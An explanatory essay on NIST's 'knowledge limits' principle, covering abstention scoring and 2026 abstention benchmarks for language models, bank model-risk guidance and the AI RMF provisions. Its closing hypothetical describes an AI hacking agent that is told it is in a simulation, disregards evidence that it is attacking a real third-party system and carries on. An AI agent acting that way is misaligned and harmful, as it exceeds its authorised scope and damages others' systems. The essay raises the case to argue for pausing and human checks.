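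"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that test instructions state a confidence target, *t*, and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each error, with 1 point for a right answer and 0 for "I don't know". For a target of 90%, the deduction is 9 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right then scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point on average, and an answer with a 95% chance scores 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5. Answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above the target. The same formula could be used to set a number for NIST's "sufficient confidence", once somebody decided how bad an error was compared with the benefit of a right answer.

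Kirichenko and colleagues found some support for this account in a model whose developers released versions from successive stages of training. The earlier stages mostly improved abstention, though they worsened it for questions with missing information. Abstention then fell after the last stage, which rewarded the model for answers that a program could check. This result is suggestive, but it concerns reward during training, not the scoring of public tests.

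A system prompt, a standing instruction given to the model before the user's question, made models abstain more often when they should, without many more unnecessary abstentions. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that this improves models' grasp of uncertainty, but the formal definition of knowledge limits concerns only what a system does. In practice, the effect also depends on wording. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes an instruction to abstain below a stated confidence level. The researchers had used this instruction with GPT-4o, but it largely failed with another model, Gemma 3 27B, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the stated level reached 80%.

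### Results from 2026

Current models differ widely in how often they abstain. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. Every question included an option to abstain and came in two versions, one with the right answer among the options and one with a wrong answer in its place. Asking a model the version without a right answer is like showing the bird classifier an apple, except that the model can decline to answer.

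| Model | Abstains with a right option | Abstains without one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% |
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% |

Removing the right answer increased abstention by only 5 percentage points on average across the eight models, and the increase was statistically significant only for Fable 5.1 and Astra.

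A high abstention rate can still be worthwhile. The published figures imply that, for every 100 questions with a correct option, Astra answered about 34 correctly and 3 wrongly and abstained on the other 63. Terra answered about 52 correctly and 48 wrongly. Under ordinary scoring, which gives a point for each correct answer and no penalty for errors, Terra scores 52 and Astra 34. If the scoring also deducts a point for each error, Astra scores 31 and Terra 4.

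Astra did worse at detecting that no option was right. A model that could reliably answer those 34 questions should have abstained on all of them once the right option was removed, but Astra's abstention rate rose by only about 11 percentage points. Language models wrote and checked the questions, and no expert in Arctic science reviewed them, so some of the supposedly right answers may be wrong. Abstaining would then be reasonable.

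Models that plan actions for robots also rarely abstain. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested such models on 6,069 image-instruction pairs. The best model abstained on 39.0% of them and the worst on 9.2%. The models abstained mostly when the object in the instruction was missing, and less often when the instruction could refer to several objects. More reasoning effort made models in the GPT 5.4 family abstain less, as reasoning training had done in the earlier tests.

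### NIST's remark about limited work

Phillips and colleagues wrote in 2021 that they knew of only limited work on algorithms' knowledge limits. By then, the softmax baseline (2016), the paper by Guo and colleagues (2017) and the energy score (2020) had all been published. The remark was wrong about work on the individual parts of the principle, as commenters had already told NIST, and it is much less accurate now.

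NIST could fill the gap in its evaluation chapter with existing measures. A developer could report calibration error, how the error rate changes with the share of inputs the system answers, and the share of strange inputs it fails to flag. The strange inputs would have to come from sources the developer had not used to fit the detector. For a language model, the developer could report how often it abstains on matched answerable and unanswerable questions, since a model that abstained on everything would score well on the unanswerable ones alone.

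The remark is still fair when applied to designed conditions. Researchers count an image as strange if it comes from another dataset or shows something outside the training categories, and they count a question as unanswerable if it has no definite answer. Neither test depends on what the system was approved to do. A bird classifier could score perfectly on all these measures and still name the birds in paintings, even if its developers had ruled out paintings as input.

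## From a rule for systems to duties for organisations

US bank supervisors warned against the misuse of models a decade before NIST published its principle, and they relied on people to enforce the limits. In their chapter on risk, Phillips and colleagues cite one of these warnings, the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually known as SR 11-7. They draw on it to name two main sources of model risk, which is the risk of harm from an invalid or misapplied model. The two sources are errors in the model and using it incorrectly or "beyond its knowledge limits".

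The term "knowledge limits" is NIST's. The Federal Reserve instead wrote about banks using a model "incorrectly or inappropriately", or misunderstanding its limitations and assumptions, and it assigned the remedies to people. Banks should review each model at least once a year, generally with staff who neither built the model nor use it. They should check that any extension of a model beyond its original scope is valid. If a bank lacks the data to test a model properly, its senior managers should know the model's limitations before they rely on it. They can then restrict the model's use, adjust its output or turn to another model.

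The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large US banks, gave NIST an example in its *Comments on the Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Draft NISTIR 8312)* (2020). If a bank has not modelled negative interest rates, it makes sure that nobody uses its interest-rate model when rates are negative. Some of these models use the logarithm of the rate, which doesn't exist for a negative number, so they fail visibly. Others would accept a rate of −0.5% and return a figure that looks like any other. Either way, the model doesn't need to detect its limit, because the bank's staff can look up the rate and stop using the model. This works because the limit depends on one public number, and it would be harder if staff had to check ten thousand photographs for apples.

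A limit can also be automatic without being part of the model. The Bank Policy Institute quoted Randal Quarles, then a Federal Reserve governor, on the circuit breakers that US regulators set up after stock market crashes. These briefly stop trading when it moves outside certain ranges. Nobody has to predict how every trading program will behave, and the programs don't have to detect a problem themselves.

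The Institute also complained that NIST's draft focused on a system's output rather than the risk management around it. It asked NIST to consider how far risk management could build trust in AI across all industries.

### What replaced SR 11-7

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, replaced SR 11-7 on April 17, 2026. The Federal Reserve issued it jointly with two other bank regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation.

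The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps the warning about misuse in a softer form. The agencies write that even a sound model with accurate outputs can carry high risk if a bank misapplies it. In 2011 the Federal Reserve called it "essential" to verify that any extension of a model was valid. The agencies now write that "sound practice involves considering additional analysis" of the new use. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, but they may still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or violations of law.

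The agencies also left out generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, and agentic AI, which plans and carries out multi-step tasks without waiting for instructions at each step. The new guidance therefore covers the interest-rate model but not a chatbot that advises customers. For systems outside its scope, the agencies expect each bank to determine the controls through its own risk management. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced that the agencies would ask for information on how banks use AI, including generative and agentic AI.

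### Four provisions of the AI RMF

NIST extended the organisational approach beyond banking in its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), released in January 2023. *AI RMF 1.0* lists outcomes for organisations to achieve under the functions Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Four of these outcomes include the idea of knowledge limits, although only MAP 2.2 and MEASURE 2.6 use the term.

NIST does not specify who should carry out these four provisions. An appendix describes the tasks of designers, testers, operators and managers, and an online companion, the Playbook, suggests actions for each outcome. From the two, a reader can work out roughly who would act, when, and what those people could show an auditor.

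| Outcome | Who would act | When | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MAP 2.2: document knowledge limits and human oversight | Designers, working with end users and testers | During design, with revisions after testing | A list of conditions outside the intended use; tests of whether users understand the output |
| MEASURE 2.5: show that the system is valid and reliable; document how far it generalises | Testers, ideally separate from the builders | Before deployment, then through monitoring | Results under defined operating conditions; logs of attempts to go beyond them |
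| MEASURE 2.6: show that the system is safe and can fail safely | Testers and operators, perhaps with independent auditors | Before deployment and regularly afterwards | Stress tests beyond known limits; a record of the conditions in which the system failed safely |
| MANAGE 2.4: be able to bypass, disengage or deactivate the system | Operators and managers with assigned responsibility | When results are inconsistent with the intended use | Thresholds for acting; backup plans; a review of each shutdown |

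MAP 2.2 and MEASURE 2.5 cover different limits. If the bird classifier's developers approved it for night-time photographs but trained it only on daytime ones, they should document how well it performs at night under MEASURE 2.5. If they never intended it for paintings, they should record that exclusion under MAP 2.2, even if the classifier identifies painted birds correctly.

The framework cites the 2021 report in section 3.5, on explainability and interpretability, but not in any of these provisions. NIST cites it there as further reading on how to describe why a system made a particular prediction. In the Playbook, NIST's *Map* lists sixteen references under MAP 2.2, most of which concern usability and human oversight, but does not include the report. The chapter on the Manage function lists it under MANAGE 2.2 as a source on explainability.

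NIST therefore reused the term "knowledge limits" without defining it in either provision or saying where it came from. It also moved the concept from explanation to documentation and safety, and MEASURE 2.9, the outcome about explaining a model, does not mention it. This arrangement is close to the view of Hadjimichael, who had objected for MITRE that the principle governed a system's use and was not a property of explanations.

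### What is left for the system to do

Suppose a company sells the bird classifier and follows all four provisions. Its manual limits the product to photographs of birds, and its test report gives the error rate for blurred photographs. A hobbyist submits the apple, and the classifier labels it a northern cardinal. The 2021 definition would have prohibited that answer, but the company has still met MAP 2.2 and MEASURE 2.5, which concern documents and tests. The error endangers nobody, so it doesn't count against MEASURE 2.6, and one mistake is unlikely to justify deactivating the product under MANAGE 2.4.

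The four provisions omit the principle's requirement of sufficient confidence. None of them sets a minimum confidence for an individual answer or requires an organisation to choose one. A classifier that labels the blurry bird a house sparrow at 35% confidence can comply if its overall error rate is acceptable and the company has documented its weaknesses. Another provision, MAP 1.5, requires organisations to set their risk tolerance, but a tolerance for a whole system doesn't determine which answers the system should withhold.

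MEASURE 2.6 keeps more of the original demand. It covers how a system behaves when made to "operate beyond its knowledge limits", which the 2021 definition forbids. Planning for that situation is more realistic for a self-driving car, which could fail safely by slowing down and pulling over. For the bird classifier beside a wind turbine, withholding an answer is safe only if the blades then stop. The developer cannot establish that by testing the classifier alone, so the evidence has to come from the whole installation.

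The Playbook's suggestions go further than the framework. Under MEASURE 2.5, NIST suggests alerting users when a system is operating outside its validity limits, asking a person to review what it did, and logging the input. Those actions amount to signalling a limit, and something has to detect that limit first. But NIST says organisations may use as many or as few of the suggestions as they like.

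Some of the suggested monitoring would also miss individual inputs. Under MEASURE 2.4, NIST proposes alerts for when the distribution of new inputs differs from the one in testing. Such an alert could reveal a change if a tenth of this month's 10,000 pictures are apples, but a single apple would hardly alter the distribution. These alerts can warn a company that its customers have started using the classifier for something else. Detecting a single apple requires the separate checks for anomalies that NIST also suggests.

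In the framework, NIST writes that people may need to intervene when a system cannot detect or correct its own errors. That is a reasonable concession, given how many strange images the detectors in recent tests missed. People can also enforce limits that a system has no information about. For example, the company can refuse to sell the classifier for use on wind turbines.

The drawback is that a limit written in a manual has an effect only if somebody reads it, notices that the conditions have changed and has the authority to act. MANAGE 2.4 covers the authority to act. In the Playbook, NIST adds that performance inconsistent with the intended use does not always lead to harm, so operators still have to judge whether a departure matters.

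### Generative AI and agents

General-purpose language models lack the clear, narrow task that, as NIST observes in the Playbook, makes a system's risks easier to map.

In July 2024 NIST released its Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1), a cross-sector companion to the AI RMF. The profile identifies risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, and more than half of it is suggested actions for managing them. One of these risks is confabulation, NIST's word for hallucination. The profile treats confabulation as a risk for the organisation to manage, which suits generative AI because developers cannot yet make it abstain reliably.

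According to the *AI Risk Management Framework* web page, NIST has since begun revising the framework and plans to update the Playbook afterwards. In April 2026 it released a concept note for a profile on AI in critical infrastructure, aimed at infrastructure operators.

Part of NIST's work on agents has been in cybersecurity. It issued a preliminary draft of a cybersecurity profile for AI before a January 2026 workshop, and was also preparing control overlays, sets of security measures tailored to particular kinds of system. Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026) reported in May that the overlays would address threats to agentic, predictive and generative AI. Protecting an agent from attackers is a different problem from keeping it within its designed conditions, although restricting its network access can help with both. An AI Agent Standards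 Initiative also began in February 2026, but Schlenoff noted in a keynote for an American National Standards Institute summit that there were not yet any consensus standards for agents.

### An agent that mistakes a real system for a simulation

Suppose a company tests how well an AI agent can break into computer systems. The testers tell the agent that it is in a simulation, but a misconfiguration has connected it to the internet, and it is attacking a system that belongs to someone else. The agent comes across evidence that its surroundings are real, discounts it and carries on.

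The agent has exceeded its knowledge limits under the 2021 definition, because the testers meant it to operate only in a simulation. A confidence threshold might not stop it, because an agent can be right about how to carry out a task while being wrong about where it is acting. A detector of unfamiliar inputs could also miss the problem, since a good simulation resembles what it simulates.

The misconfiguration is a human failure. Under MAP 2.2 of the Playbook, NIST suggests documenting a system's connections to external networks, including the internet. But documentation records what people believe about a system. If the testers wrongly believe the agent has no internet access, the document will be wrong too, and only a check of the actual connection will reveal the mistake. Once the test is running, the agent has evidence of the mistake and could limit the harm by acting on it.

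To act on that evidence, the agent would have to doubt what the testers have said about its conditions. Realistic simulations contain realistic details, and an agent that stopped at every one would be useless for testing. But stopping unnecessarily does much less harm than breaking into somebody else's system. As with the eagle near the wind turbine, the agent should therefore pause even when the chance of the worse outcome is low. It could then ask the testers to check the connection, provided the organisation has given somebody the job of answering.
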